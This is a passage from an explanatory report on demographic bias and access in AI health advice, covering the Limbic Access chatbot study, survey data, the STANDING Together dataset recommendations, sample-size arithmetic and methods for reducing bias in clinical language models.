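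*Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment* (Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a chatbot called Limbic Access could bring in more of these patients. The chatbot appears on a service's website, collects personal details and takes the patient through standard symptom questionnaires. The study is about access rather than biased advice, because the chatbot does not recommend a treatment.

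The researchers compared 14 services that introduced the chatbot with 14 similar services that used an online form, over the three months before and after the launch. The data covered about 129,400 patients. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2024, and The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?* summarises its figures.

| Change in referrals | Services with the chatbot | Matched services |
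|---|---|---|
| All patients | 30,690 to 36,070 | 30,425 to 32,240 |
| Asian and Asian British patients | +39% | +8% |
| Black and Black British patients | +40% | +4% |
| Non-binary patients | +179% | −5% |

The study reports overall increases of 15% and 6%. The 15% seems to be a slip, because it is the increase as a share of the later total. The counts give an increase of 17.5% over the earlier total. The chatbot services would have received about 3,500 fewer referrals if referrals had grown only as fast as at the matched services. The percentage increase for non-binary patients is so large partly because the group is small. In the 2023 preprint it was 235%, and the width of its confidence interval implies a rise from about 100 people to about 330.

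The services were not assigned the chatbot at random, so something else may explain part of the increase. Habicht and colleagues acknowledge that the services that adopted it may have been more open to innovation. Those services may also have advertised more to minority communities. The researchers say that no service introduced the chatbot as part of a wider digital programme, and that referrals rose when it launched. The chatbot may also have changed how many patients stated their ethnicity or gender. If people who would have left these questions blank on a form answered them for the chatbot, recorded minority referrals would rise without any new patients.

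The explanation for the larger increases among minorities is also uncertain. The researchers used a program to sort 42,332 comments from chatbot users by theme. Patients from gender minorities more often mentioned that no human was involved, and Black and Asian patients more often wrote that the process had made them realise they needed help. But the comments averaged only 51 characters and didn't include people who gave up halfway, and the program was only moderately accurate.

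*LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19*, an interview study in north-west England, offers some independent support. Bisexual and gender minority participants preferred self-referral because it felt anonymous and spared them judgement. But an online form offers much of the same privacy, so this doesn't show that the AI made the difference.

Five of the six researchers worked for Limbic, the company that sells the chatbot, and held shares in it. The sixth was a paid consultant. NICE, the body that advises the NHS on treatments and technology, noted in its *Committee discussion* that most of the evidence on such tools came from the companies that sell them or from researchers affiliated with those companies. The committee said this did not invalidate the findings but showed the importance of independent research.

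NICE nevertheless gave conditional approval in July 2025. *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025) allows services to use Limbic Access and a competing tool from Wysa while the companies and services gather more evidence, which the draft guidance expected to take three years. The committee worried about people without a suitable device, people who speak English as an additional language, and people who avoid digital services because of domestic violence. It concluded that they were unlikely to lose out as long as services kept other referral routes.

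More referrals narrow a gap in care only if the patients then get treatment. Habicht and colleagues found no sign that the chatbot reduced the share of patients who were assessed, but they looked at all patients together. The drop-off among minority patients in south London makes it important to know whether the additional Black and Asian patients were assessed and treated as often as others. NICE's list of evidence gaps covers information quality, acceptability, staff time, users' experience and cost, but not this question. A randomised trial listed by Veeva, with a planned 5,400 patients, is meant to test whether AI-supported information collection improves treatment outcomes and reduces drop-out. It could help answer the question if it reports results by ethnic group.

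### Who turns to AI, and why

Some groups may gain or lose more from AI advice because they use it more. In the Pew survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, 56% of Asian adults used chatbots for health, compared with 39% of Hispanic, 35% of Black and 29% of White adults. The Asian sample included only English speakers. The share was 44% among college graduates and 23% among people with no education beyond high school, so if the advice is good, better-educated people are the most likely to benefit.

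Poorer and younger users are more likely to turn to AI for health because care is expensive or hard to get. In a KFF survey of adults who had used AI for health in the past year, 65% named quick information as a major reason, and 36% said they were more comfortable looking up health questions privately. Overall, 19% named the cost of seeing a provider, compared with 32% of those with household incomes below $40,000. Not having a provider or an appointment was a major reason for 38% of users under 30 and 6% of those aged 50 or over.

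Some users turn to AI because of how clinicians have treated them. In a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025, 21% of recent users had done so because a provider had dismissed or ignored them (Raynes and Maese, *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*). The article breaks down reasons by age and income but not by race, so it can't show whether the groups whom doctors undertreat are the ones turning to chatbots. Among users with household incomes below $24,000, 32% had used AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2% of those with incomes of $180,000 or more.

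People who have used AI for health advice trust it much more than people who have not. In the KFF poll, 69% of people who had used AI for physical health trusted it at least a fair amount for reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. For mental health, the figures were 62% and 16%. Gallup's survey, which offered a neutral option, found less trust among recent users. A third trusted the information, a third distrusted it and only 4% trusted it strongly. The public is more sceptical about emotional support. In the Pew survey, 36% said that chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for depression and 17% said that they do more to help, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support*.

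People use chatbots for privacy, to avoid an embarrassing conversation, but 77% of adults in the KFF poll worried about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools. Even so, 41% of those who had used AI for health had uploaded personal medical information. These uploads give a model more information to work with, but also more identity cues and more of what earlier clinicians wrote.

Most people seem to use AI alongside professional care. Among the young people surveyed by McBain and colleagues, those who had recently spoken with a physician about their mental health were more likely to ask a chatbot for advice (adjusted odds ratio 1.89). But 14% of recent users in the Gallup survey said that AI advice had led them to skip a visit in the past 30 days. Raynes and Maese estimate that this represents about 14 million adults. That looks too high, because West Health (2026), Gallup's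 partner in the survey, estimates that just over 66 million adults have ever used AI for health, and 14% of that is about 9 million. The survey also does not show how many of the skipped visits were necessary.

### The comparison with human care

One argument for AI advice is that it should be compared with the care people would otherwise get, which may be biased or unavailable. *Access to psychological therapies amongst patients with a mental health diagnosis* followed patients in south London for ten years. Among 110,419 people with a mental disorder recorded in primary care, 34% received no treatment. Patients from minority groups were more likely than White British patients to be offered only medication. NICE's clinical experts estimated that about 13% of people with anxiety or depression receive a course of NHS Talking Therapies in a year.

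A chatbot that serves one group worse than another could still narrow the gap in how many people get help. Suppose clinicians help 60 of every 100 people with depression in group A and 40 of every 100 in group B. If a chatbot then helps half of the 40 untreated people in group A and 40% of the 60 in group B, the totals rise to 80 and 64, and the gap falls from 20 people to 16.

The result changes if the chatbot replaces care. If 10 of the 40 people in group B who would have seen a clinician rely on the chatbot instead, clinicians help 30 people and the chatbot helps 28 of the other 70 (40%). The total for group B is then 58, and the gap widens to 22. Whether AI narrows or widens a gap therefore depends on how biased the advice is and on who gives up other care, which current surveys measure only roughly.

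A common reply is that a widely used model repeats the same error everywhere. A patient whose doctor dismisses their pain can see another doctor, but another clinic may use the same model. Suppose that each opinion has a probability p of being wrong, and that r measures how strongly the errors are correlated, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). Then

probability that both opinions are wrong = p² + r × p × (1 − p).

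If the chance of error (p) is 20%, two doctors who err independently are both wrong 4% of the time, while two clinics that share an identical error are both wrong 20% of the time. Real doctors fall between these cases because they learn from the same textbooks and read each other's notes. If the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.3, both are wrong about 9% of the time. Models' answers also vary, but a systematic bias persists across them.

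This reply is serious because so many people use these systems. Hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT health questions every week, and Limbic says it has served 45% of NHS Talking Therapies. On the other hand, a company can correct a shared model for everyone at once, as the manufacturer's test of a new label for the cost-based risk algorithm suggested. Nobody can retrain thousands of doctors that quickly, but this advantage depends on someone finding the error and the company fixing it.

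To find out whether models or clinicians are more biased, researchers would need to give both the same cases and vary the patient's identity. Most existing comparisons lack one of these features. Moore and colleagues found that human therapists responded to psychiatric symptoms more appropriately than models, but their test did not compare groups of patients. Young and Matthews tested whether models reproduce clinicians' racial disparity in pain care, and predicted that non-White names would lower the models' pain ratings and opioid recommendations. The models showed no such pattern, but the human figures came from different patients, in real hospitals.

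It is also uncertain how biased clinicians are without AI. Hospital records show that Black patients in the United States get less pain treatment, but in the two experiments with AI advice, clinicians working without it did not measurably disadvantage Black patients. Doctors may show less bias when they know researchers are watching, or the disparities may arise from things a written case leaves out, such as crowding, insurance and rushed conversations. A model could therefore be less biased than everyday care but more biased than clinicians in an experiment.

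In *Influence of psychiatric or social backgrounds on clinical decision making*, doctors in training at five teaching hospitals read eight case vignettes. One group read a neutral version of each case, and the other read the same case with an added detail, such as a history of schizophrenia or frequent visits for free medical care. Researchers could give both versions to a chatbot and measure whether the added details change its decisions more than they change doctors'.

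## Building and documenting diverse datasets

Developers who want less biased AI health advice can start by including more of the people current datasets leave out and recording who is in the data. Both steps matter for testing as well as training. A chatbot is trained mostly on general text that nobody can sort by patient group, but its developer can still test its advice on well-documented cases. The main international guidance, STANDING Together, concentrates on documentation. Most published datasets fall well short of that guidance, and many include too few patients from small groups to show whether a tool works for those groups.

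### What diversity asks for in practice

Gaps in a dataset start with who is included. Hospital records leave out people who can't reach a hospital, and a questionnaire in one language leaves out people who can't read it. In trials of AI medical devices, researchers excluded pregnant patients from a third of radiology trials and 42% of cardiovascular ones, according to an expert quoted in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*. They almost always excluded children and often left out people who did not speak English. Most health datasets also come from a small number of countries.

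Researchers can lose information about small groups when they clean the records. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), which used several large collections of X-rays, treated every recorded sex other than male or female as missing. This is a common way to handle small categories, but it prevents anyone from checking how a model performs for those patients. A diverse dataset also needs a label that measures the same thing in every group, and developers need to report a tool's results for each group as well as overall.

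### The STANDING Together recommendations

STANDING Together is a set of 29 recommendations, 18 for people who build health datasets and 11 for people who use them to develop or test AI. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) describes how the project developed them. The team drafted the recommendations from a literature review and a survey, then ran a Delphi study, in which a panel votes on proposals in several rounds and the organisers revise them between votes. The first online round had 194 participants from 25 countries, the second had 106, and the third, on a single late proposal, had 71. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to the project, including those who took part in consultations and interviews.

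The online votes removed no proposals, because the organisers would drop one only if at least 75% of voters wanted to exclude it. The selection took place at a two-day meeting of 26 people in June 2023, where each item needed 70% of the votes. The meeting removed three items and added one.

The builders' list covers what a dataset's documentation should contain.

| Item | Content of the documentation |
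|---|---|
| 1.1a Summary | Origin, purpose and content in plain language |
| 1.1b Identity and access | Permanent identifier, release dates, permitted uses and route to access |
| 1.1c Purpose | Reasons for creating the dataset, its makers and funders, and uses to avoid |
| 1.1d Origin | Original setting, reasons for choosing it, and what patients heard about the use of their data |
| 1.1e Sampling | Method of selecting records and combining sources, including changes to demographic categories |
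| 1.1f Changes over time | Shifts in the population, medical practice or data collection |
| 1.2a Groups | Groups present, groups missing and the reasons |
| 1.2b Personal attributes | Method of recording or merging them, and the share marked "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say" |
| 1.2c Groups at risk | Attributes linked to worse health, as totals only if individual data could endanger people |
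| 1.3a Limitations | Known or expected bias and error in the dataset as a whole |
| 1.3b Modified data | Altered or synthetic data, with reasons and methods |
| 1.3c Missing data | Amount, causes and differences between groups |
| 1.3d Measurement | Bias from devices or processing, such as oximeters that overestimate blood oxygen in people with darker skin |
| 1.3e Exclusion | People whom the collection may have shut out |
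| 1.3f Labels | Who chose them and how, and which carry a high risk of bias, such as proxies |
| 1.4a Ethics and governance | Data protection laws, permissions, privacy measures and communities' rights over their data |
| 1.4b Participation | Role of patients and the public |
| 1.4c Assessments | Any formal assessment of bias or social impact |

The users' list covers what developers and testers should do with the data.

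| Item | Task for the user |
|---|---|
| 2.1a Documentation | Supply documentation that follows the builders' list |
| 2.2a Groups of interest | Name in advance the groups that the tool might harm or serve worse |
| 2.2b Fit | Justify that the data represent the intended patients, and report gaps |
| 2.2c Use of attributes | Report any use of attributes such as race, whether as input, proxy or label |
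| 2.2d Results by group | Compare the named groups with each other and with the overall result |
| 2.2e Unexpected gaps | Look for poor results in other groups |
| 2.2f Adjustments | Report any attempt to change results between groups, such as separate thresholds |
| 2.3a Limitations | Report the data's limits and what they imply for the tool |
| 2.3b Purpose | Report differences between the dataset's purpose and the tool's |
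| 2.3c Earlier assessments | Review existing assessments of the tool and the data |
| 2.4a Risks | State the clinical risks of any gap or uncertainty, and plan how to reduce them |

None of the 29 items sets a minimum number or share of patients from any group. A dataset with no Black patients could satisfy the builders' list if its documentation reported and explained the gap. Alderman and colleagues deliberately left out such minimums. They want builders to treat an honest account of a gap as a strength, and no single quota would make sense in both Birmingham and Nairobi. As a result, the recommendations improve a tool only if somebody reads the documentation and acts on it.

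The project was not designed specifically for large general-purpose models, though its authors expect the principles to apply to them. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot on therapy transcripts could follow the whole builders' list. The items on personal attributes make little sense for a dataset of billions of web pages, because the writers' backgrounds are mostly unknown. The items on testing in the users' list still apply, since a company can name the groups it is worried about and publish results for each.

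### How far published datasets comply

Builders who want to follow the recommendations have no ready-made form to use. Heinke, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, split the builders' list into 51 pieces of information and checked five existing documentation templates against it. The most complete template, a health-specific form called Healthsheet, covers 29 of the 51. Thirteen items are missing from all five templates, including the makers' competing interests and the bias that labelling may introduce.

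Hardly anyone fills in these templates for health data. The researchers found completed forms for 254 datasets, but only 18 of the forms described health datasets. They searched in 2024, before the full recommendations came out that December, so the count is only a baseline for measuring the effect of STANDING Together. The work involved is one likely obstacle. The team's own Healthsheet for a diabetes dataset took more than 15 people over two months. Laws and Cockburn (2025), in *Data Fit for Health Equity*, point to cost and a lack of practical tools. They note that regulators in the United Kingdom and Australia have acknowledged the recommendations, which remain best-practice guidance.

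Many datasets lack basic facts about their patients. *Diversity, inclusivity and traceability of mammography datasets* (Laws, Palmer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 254 collections of breast images. About one in eight reported race or ethnicity, and 30% reported whether patients were female or male. Only one specified whether "female" and "male" referred to sex or gender. Of the 72 datasets in *Diversity and inclusion within datasets in heart failure*, 85% reported sex or gender, 29% race or ethnicity, and 11% socioeconomic status. Among people whose race or ethnicity was known, 89% were White.

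Missing patient details also make it hard to measure how well a dataset represents different groups. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) covers 1.1 million public skin images, many without a recorded age, gender or skin type. The paper used models to infer the missing details, and estimated that children make up about 3% of the images and that dark skin is also scarce. The proportions matched those in the labelled images, which the paper takes as evidence that the unlabelled images are no more diverse. However, if the models were trained on the labelled images, they would tend to reproduce those proportions even if the unlabelled images were more diverse.

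Mental health researchers don't use some of the diversity information available to them. *Evaluation of diversity characteristics in a large mental healthcare data platform* (Broadbent, Woods and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 362 papers based on the records of a south London mental health trust. Ethnicity was available for 86.5% of patients, and 80.4% of the papers reported it. Information on homelessness was available for 97.5% of patients, but only 5.8% of the papers reported it, although audits have found that mentioning homelessness can change a model's advice. Religion was available for 14.3% of patients.

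Forcing staff to fill in a field may not improve the data. After the trust made the ethnicity field mandatory in 2023, the records soon looked 100% complete because none were blank, but staff had frequently chosen "not stated". Reporting the share of unknown answers under item 1.2b guards against this problem.

Studies of finished products also often omit demographic details. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) examined 545 studies of 252 radiology products on sale. Only 77 studies reported both the number of patients and the tool's performance by sex, age or race, and only 8 did so for race or ethnicity. Newer studies were not significantly more likely to report performance by group.

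An overall result can hide a serious failure. If a tool finds a known share of all cases, the lowest possible share in one group is

1 − (1 − overall share found) / (group's share of all cases).

Walston and colleagues applied this to a chest X-ray product that found 84% of cases on average in studies where women made up 47% of patients. If women also made up 47% of the cases, and the tool found every case in men, it would have found only 66% of the cases in women (1 − 0.16 / 0.47). If a group has 14% of the cases, a tool could find 86% of cases overall and none in that group. These are extreme possibilities, not estimates, but nobody can rule them out without results by group.

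### How many patients a group needs

Reporting by group helps only if the groups are large enough. If a tool finds a share p of the cases among n patients who have the condition, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n).

Suppose the tool finds 80% of cases. The table also shows how many people a study would need if one in ten has the condition and the group makes up 5% of the population.

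| Patients in the group with the condition | Margin of error | People needed from the group | People needed in a random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±17.5 points | 200 | 4,000 |
| 100 | ±7.8 points | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 400 | ±3.9 points | 4,000 | 80,000 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many patients. The simple formula is also unreliable for small groups, so *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) used the more reliable Wilson interval. For a tool that found 16 of 20 cases, this interval runs from 58% to 92%, so the tool might miss as many as 42% of cases or as few as 8%.

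Enlarging the majority group does not reduce the margin of error much. With 20 patients in one group and 400 in the other, the margin for the difference between them is ±18 points, almost the same as for the small group alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap between 80% and 75%, a tester needs about 1,090 patients with the condition in each group. Testing many groups requires even more patients. The same paper used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. With 20 comparisons, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0025, and the number of patients needed almost doubles, to about 2,080 per group.

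Few studies come close to this. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* gives the example of a model that predicts acute kidney injury. A standard calculation gives a minimum of 511 participants, but a random sample of that size would include only about 40 Black and 13 Asian people, and only some of them would have the injury. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* had data on 45,602 women, but 25 of its 29 subgroups contained fewer than 300 positive cases. Among 83 cases with no specified ethnicity, sensitivity (the share of cancers found) was 6 points lower with AI than with human readers alone, with an interval from 12.7 points lower to 0.6 points higher. The paper reports "no notable differences" between subgroups, but the study could easily have missed one in groups this small.

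Researchers can avoid needing a very large random sample by recruiting extra people from small groups. In the table's example, they could recruit 4,000 people from the group instead of randomly sampling 80,000 people. They can also pool several datasets if the categories mean the same thing in each.

### Does adding the missing groups help?

More data from a group should reduce errors caused by having too few of its members in the training data, but not errors caused by the inputs or the label. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's error rate in a group is a fixed floor plus 1/√n, where n is the number of training records from that group. With a floor of 15% for both groups, group A has 10,000 records and an error rate of 16%, while group B has 400 records and an error rate of 20%. Adding 9,600 records from group B would close the gap.

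Now suppose that group B's floor is 25%, because the inputs contain less information about its members' illness. The same effort would lower its error rate from 30% to 26% and leave a gap of 10 points. A developer can find out which situation applies by training on a quarter, then half, then all of group B's records. If the error rate is still falling when all the records are used, collecting more is probably worthwhile.

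The studies described earlier give little reason to expect that more of the same text would close racial gaps in detecting depression from language. Training on Black users' own posts did not improve predictions for them, and extra examples did not reliably reduce GPT-4o-mini's racial gaps.

In medical imaging, the case for more data is stronger but still partly an inference. *Fairness in Cardiac Magnetic Resonance Imaging* found that a model built on an imbalanced British database worked poorly across racial groups. The imbalance is a plausible cause, but poor performance in a group does not alone prove that more scans would improve it. Dermatologists have built Diverse Dermatology Images, a collection with more varied skin tones, but *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a 2026 review, notes that it is still small compared with the large X-ray collections.

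Outside rich countries, local data may be most useful for testing a tool in the places where people will use it. *Automated Fidelity Monitoring of Lay-Delivered Mental Health Interventions Using Large Language Models* describes a Kenyan system, shamiriAI, that rates how closely trained lay workers follow a mental health programme. The researchers compared its ratings with human ratings in 52 sessions and checked whether the gap between the two varied with the worker's sex or age. They call these checks exploratory, and 52 sessions could reveal only large differences between groups. Because the checks covered only the workers' characteristics, they don't show whether the ratings are equally accurate for different clients.

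Adding records cannot correct a biased label, as the cost-based risk score showed. Good documentation can reveal the problem before anyone trains a model on the data, because builders following item 1.3f flag proxies such as cost.

### Synthetic patients

When data from real patients are scarce, developers can generate synthetic patients, which are artificial records made to resemble real data. Alderman and colleagues warn that using them to fill out an under-represented group may itself introduce bias. Part of the problem is that synthetic records can make results look more precise than they are. If a program produces 400 synthetic patients from 20 real ones, the margin of error in the example above seems to shrink from 17.5 points to 4, but the evidence still comes from 20 people.

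An LLM can add detail that the 20 patients did not supply, but it may draw it from stereotypes. It may also leave out some kinds of patients. For example, none of the simulated people described earlier had the most severe depression. The same 2026 review cites evidence that image generators can under-represent darker skin or produce pictures that are unreliable for diagnosis.

Synthetic cases are still useful for counterfactual audits. These audits need two patients who differ only in identity, which real patients never do. Synthetic records may also let researchers test software without access to real patients' files. It makes sense to use synthetic patients for these tests and for training experiments, and to measure a tool's accuracy on real patients.

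### Categories that don't travel

Countries define race and ethnicity differently, and in some places tribe or caste matters more for health. Pooling data from India, Kenya and the United States under American racial categories could hide the local differences that matter most. Alderman and colleagues therefore avoid a fixed list of attributes and advise dataset builders to share the original categories alongside any merged ones. This approach preserves local detail but makes results harder to compare across countries and leaves more groups too small to test.

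Even a widely used category may be a poor measure. Dermatology datasets often record the Fitzpatrick skin type, which runs from I (palest) to VI (darkest). Its inventor did not design it as a general scale of skin tone, and researchers have questioned whether different assessors would give the same person the same type.

Documentation may need updating after release, because researchers often discover a dataset's faults only by using it. *In the Picture* (2025) proposes a living review of medical imaging datasets that would add newly found biases and shortcuts to each dataset's public record.

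### The privacy cost of recording identity

Patients become easier to identify as a dataset records more about them. Suppose a file of 10,000 mental health patients gives each person's age band (10 options), gender (3), ethnicity (8), religion (6) and sexual orientation (4). There are 5,760 possible combinations, with fewer than two patients for each on average, so many patients would have a combination that no one else in the file shares. A neighbour or employer who knew those five facts about someone could find their diagnosis. In some countries, a record of someone's sexual orientation could lead to prison or execution. Mental health files add to the danger because clinicians' notes describe relationships, trauma and drug use.

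Publishing totals instead of individual data, as item 1.2c allows, helps protect patients' privacy. Totals show who is in a dataset, but testers need to link each patient's group to the model's answer to tell whether the model fails that group. This conflict between privacy and testing is greatest for small groups, whose members are the easiest to identify and for whom there is the least evidence.

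Controlled access is a better compromise for research. The London trust removes identifying details from its records and releases data only for projects that a patient-chaired committee approves, so researchers can still compare groups. Deleting the identity columns protects people less than it seems to, because clinical notes can reveal the same information. Broadbent and colleagues mention a program, built to study inequality, that identifies LGBTQ+ patients from the text of their notes.

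Developers might also look for failures without using identity data. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) tested a method that automatically groups similar chest X-rays or skin images and measures a model's accuracy in each group. It revealed larger gaps in accuracy than a comparison by recorded characteristics such as sex. A hospital could use the method to learn that a model fails some of its patients, but it would still need identity data to find out whether most of those patients belonged to one ethnic group.

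## Correcting models and testing them before release

Better datasets mainly improve future models. To correct an existing model, developers and hospitals can change its instructions, remove the patient's identity from the prompt, train the model further or supply it with medical guidelines. The first three methods have reduced measured bias in some models, but an instruction that reduces bias in one model can increase it in another. Developers and hospitals therefore need to test each remedy on the exact model that will use it.

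Early research offered little guidance on correcting biased models. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 24 studies published up to July 2024. Only seven tried to reduce disparities, and six of those reported success. Four of the seven reworded the prompt, and the other three adjusted older language models, including one for legal text. The reviewers warn that journals publish negative results less often, so the success rate is probably too high.

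### Instructions in the prompt

The simplest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to disregard irrelevant facts. Bhansali, Westover and Goldenholz (2025), in *Is it possible to vaccinate AI against bias?*, tested such an "inoculation" on six chatbots. They wrote one case about diagnosing epilepsy and one about treating it, each in two versions with the same symptoms and test results. In the diagnostic case, the patient was either a male banker from Texas or an undocumented woman from Mexico in dirty clothes. The added sentence asked for the most likely diagnosis "after all irrelevant facts are removed". Each chatbot answered each of the eight prompts ten times, for 480 answers in total.

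| Share of correct answers | Affluent man | Poor woman | Gap before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, original prompt | 58% | 13% | 45 points |
| Diagnosis, with inoculation | 68% | 42% | 27 points |
| Treatment, original prompt | 63% | 38% | 25 points |
| Treatment, with inoculation | 67% | 58% | 8 points |

These averages combine opposite results. Gemini 3 Pro's correct diagnoses for the woman rose from 0 to 10 out of 10, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 3 to 0. On treatment, Sonnet's gap shrank from 80 points to 10, but this was partly because its correct answers for the man fell from 10 to 7. Measuring only the gap would make that decline look like an improvement.

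The two versions differed in sex, origin and wealth, so the test can't show which mattered. Sex may be relevant to the diagnosis, because seizures with a psychological cause can look like epilepsy and are more common in women. With only two cases, the study shows that a short instruction can have a large effect, but not how often it would help.

Young and Matthews tested three remedies on thousands of cases in their triage audit. One prompt told the models to use only clinical severity, another left out the patient's name, age and gender, and a third asked for step-by-step reasoning. The table shows how often the rating differed between the male and female versions of a case.

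| Model | Original prompt | Fairness instruction | Identity and age removed | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 11.7% | 0.5% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.3% | 11.9% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 38.1% | 4.8% | 46.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 34.3% | 13.5% | 46.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 48.9% | 63.5% | 63.9% |

Without the fairness instruction, Gemini rated the woman as less urgent 1.34 times as often as the man. The instruction cut this ratio to 1.10 without reducing agreement with human triage ratings. DeepSeek's ratio barely changed, from 2.15 to 2.12. In GPT-4.1-Nano, the instruction nearly quadrupled the number of changed ratings, and the model then rated the man as less urgent more often than the woman. Some of the extra changes may be noise, because the researchers did not rerun identical prompts with that instruction.

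Step-by-step reasoning reduced agreement with the human ratings in all five models. Gemini gave 93% of patients the most urgent rating, so its unchanged figure in the table does not show whether it is fair.

*Assessing and mitigating demographic bias in large language models for diagnostic radiology* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this result, but it is weak evidence both that the models it tested were biased and that step-by-step reasoning removed the bias. The researchers gave 286 published cases to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, varying the patient's race and sex. They found ten significant differences between groups with a basic prompt, four when the prompt asked the model to repeat and reconcile its diagnosis, and none with step-by-step reasoning. But the design involves 288 comparisons, and the researchers did not correct for that number.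 At the 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 14 significant results, and they found 14 in total.

Even very explicit instructions can fail. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, every prompt listed details that the model must not use, including race, insurance and housing. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, still changed its rating in 41% of cases when the researchers added one detail about the patient's background or circumstances. The researchers didn't test prompts without the list, so the audit can't show whether the instruction helped.

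Asking a model to consider fairness can also make it add demographic details that were not in the question. Mardian and Liu (2026), in *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts*, added one sentence about equity to 2,000 medical exam questions and tested 47 models. The share of answers with such details rose from 0.7% to 33.1%. A neutral sentence of similar length had far less effect. Most of the additions were general statements about populations, but in one example Claude Sonnet 4.6 discussed rates among Black and Hispanic women and switched to the wrong thyroid diagnosis.

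A grading model judged that such details changed 2.4% of answers, almost always to a wrong option. Overall accuracy fell only from 72.8% to 72.0%, so the instruction may also have corrected some answers, or the grader may have attributed errors to it that would have happened anyway. The rate of added details ranged from 14% to 56% depending on the wording. The study did not measure whether the equity sentence reduced bias, so it cannot show whether the side effect is worth accepting.

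### Removing identity from the prompt

Software can delete a patient's name, gender and race before the model reads a case. In the triage audit, this should have made the two versions of each case identical, so any remaining difference in ratings would be noise. Nemotron's ratings still differed 63.5% of the time, compared with 43.8% before the deletion. This suggests that much of the original difference was noise too, although the ages were also missing, which may have made its ratings less stable. DeepSeek changed its ratings about as often as before, but they no longer tilted two to one against women. Counting only how often ratings changed would not have shown that this bias had been removed.

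Deleting information can make the advice less accurate. Young and Matthews measured the models' agreement with human triage on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. After the deletion, agreement fell slightly for Gemini (0.60 to 0.58), more for DeepSeek (0.54 to 0.45) and by about half for Nemotron (0.44 to 0.21). Removing age probably caused some of this loss, because age matters in triage, and a hospital could leave it in.

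Removing all identifying clues is also difficult outside a test. Young and Matthews cite work by Zhang showing that indirect clues in clinical text can trigger bias after the explicit identifiers are gone. Gourabathina and colleagues also found that models made more errors for women even without any gender cue. Chatbots add another difficulty because users' dialect, spelling and earlier questions are part of what they write.

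### Further training

Fine-tuning changes the model itself. Poulain, Fayyaz and Beheshti (2024), in *Aligning (Medical) LLMs for (Counterfactual) Fairness*, built their training data from about 1,500 medical questions in four steps:

1. A stronger "teacher" model, Gemini, answers a question that doesn't mention the patient's identity.
2. The teacher adds a randomly chosen gender, race or ethnicity to the question.
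3. The model in training answers this new question twice.
4. A program marks the answer closer in meaning to the teacher's as the winner.

Training then makes winning answers more probable than losing ones. If W and L are the scores of the winner and the loser, based on how probable the model finds each answer for its length, and m is a required margin, the training program reduces

loss = −log [ 1 / (1 + e^−(W − L − m)) ].

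The loss is 0.69 when the winner leads by exactly the margin and 0.13 when it leads by 2 more than the margin. Training on many questions this way teaches the model to answer as if the identity were absent.

The researchers tested four small open-weight models on separate cases about pain, referral and the perception of patients. Before training, one medical model's probability of recommending a scan or a referral differed between groups by more than 15 percentage points on 6 of 10 questions, and by as much as 35. Training reduced the gaps in all four models, with no major loss of accuracy on 500 biomedical questions. The training worked nearly as well when each model served as its own teacher.

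Poulain and colleagues acknowledge that the method picks whichever answer is closer to the teacher's, though both answers may be fair or both unfair. Training towards an answer without identity would also teach the model to ignore identity when it matters medically, so developers have to remove those questions first. The models date from 2024 or earlier. The method also requires access to a model's parameters, which a hospital using a commercial chatbot does not have.

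Fine-tuning a model on the task itself may reduce bias without any fairness data. For the audit of children's triage, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on more than 117,000 cases with nurses' urgency ratings. The share of ratings that changed when a detail was added fell from 16.0% to 5.3%. It also stayed low on a second set of 245 handbook-style cases, but that set may not be independent because the training data included 245 cases of the same kind.

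The researchers also added findings that should make a case more urgent, because a model that gave every child the same rating would pass a test of consistency alone. The fine-tuned model raised the urgency for every child with an active seizure, while the original model did so for 86%. Some bias remained after fine-tuning. A note that the child had arrived during a busy night or weekend lowered the urgency in 10.5% of cases, although crowding does not make a child less ill. Nurses' ratings can also be biased, and a model trained on them could repeat their mistakes while still giving consistent answers.

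### Reading guidelines before answering

With retrieval, software searches a medical library for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. This could help with outdated claims, since a current guideline in the prompt can outweigh old text from training. It could also do harm if the library contains those claims.

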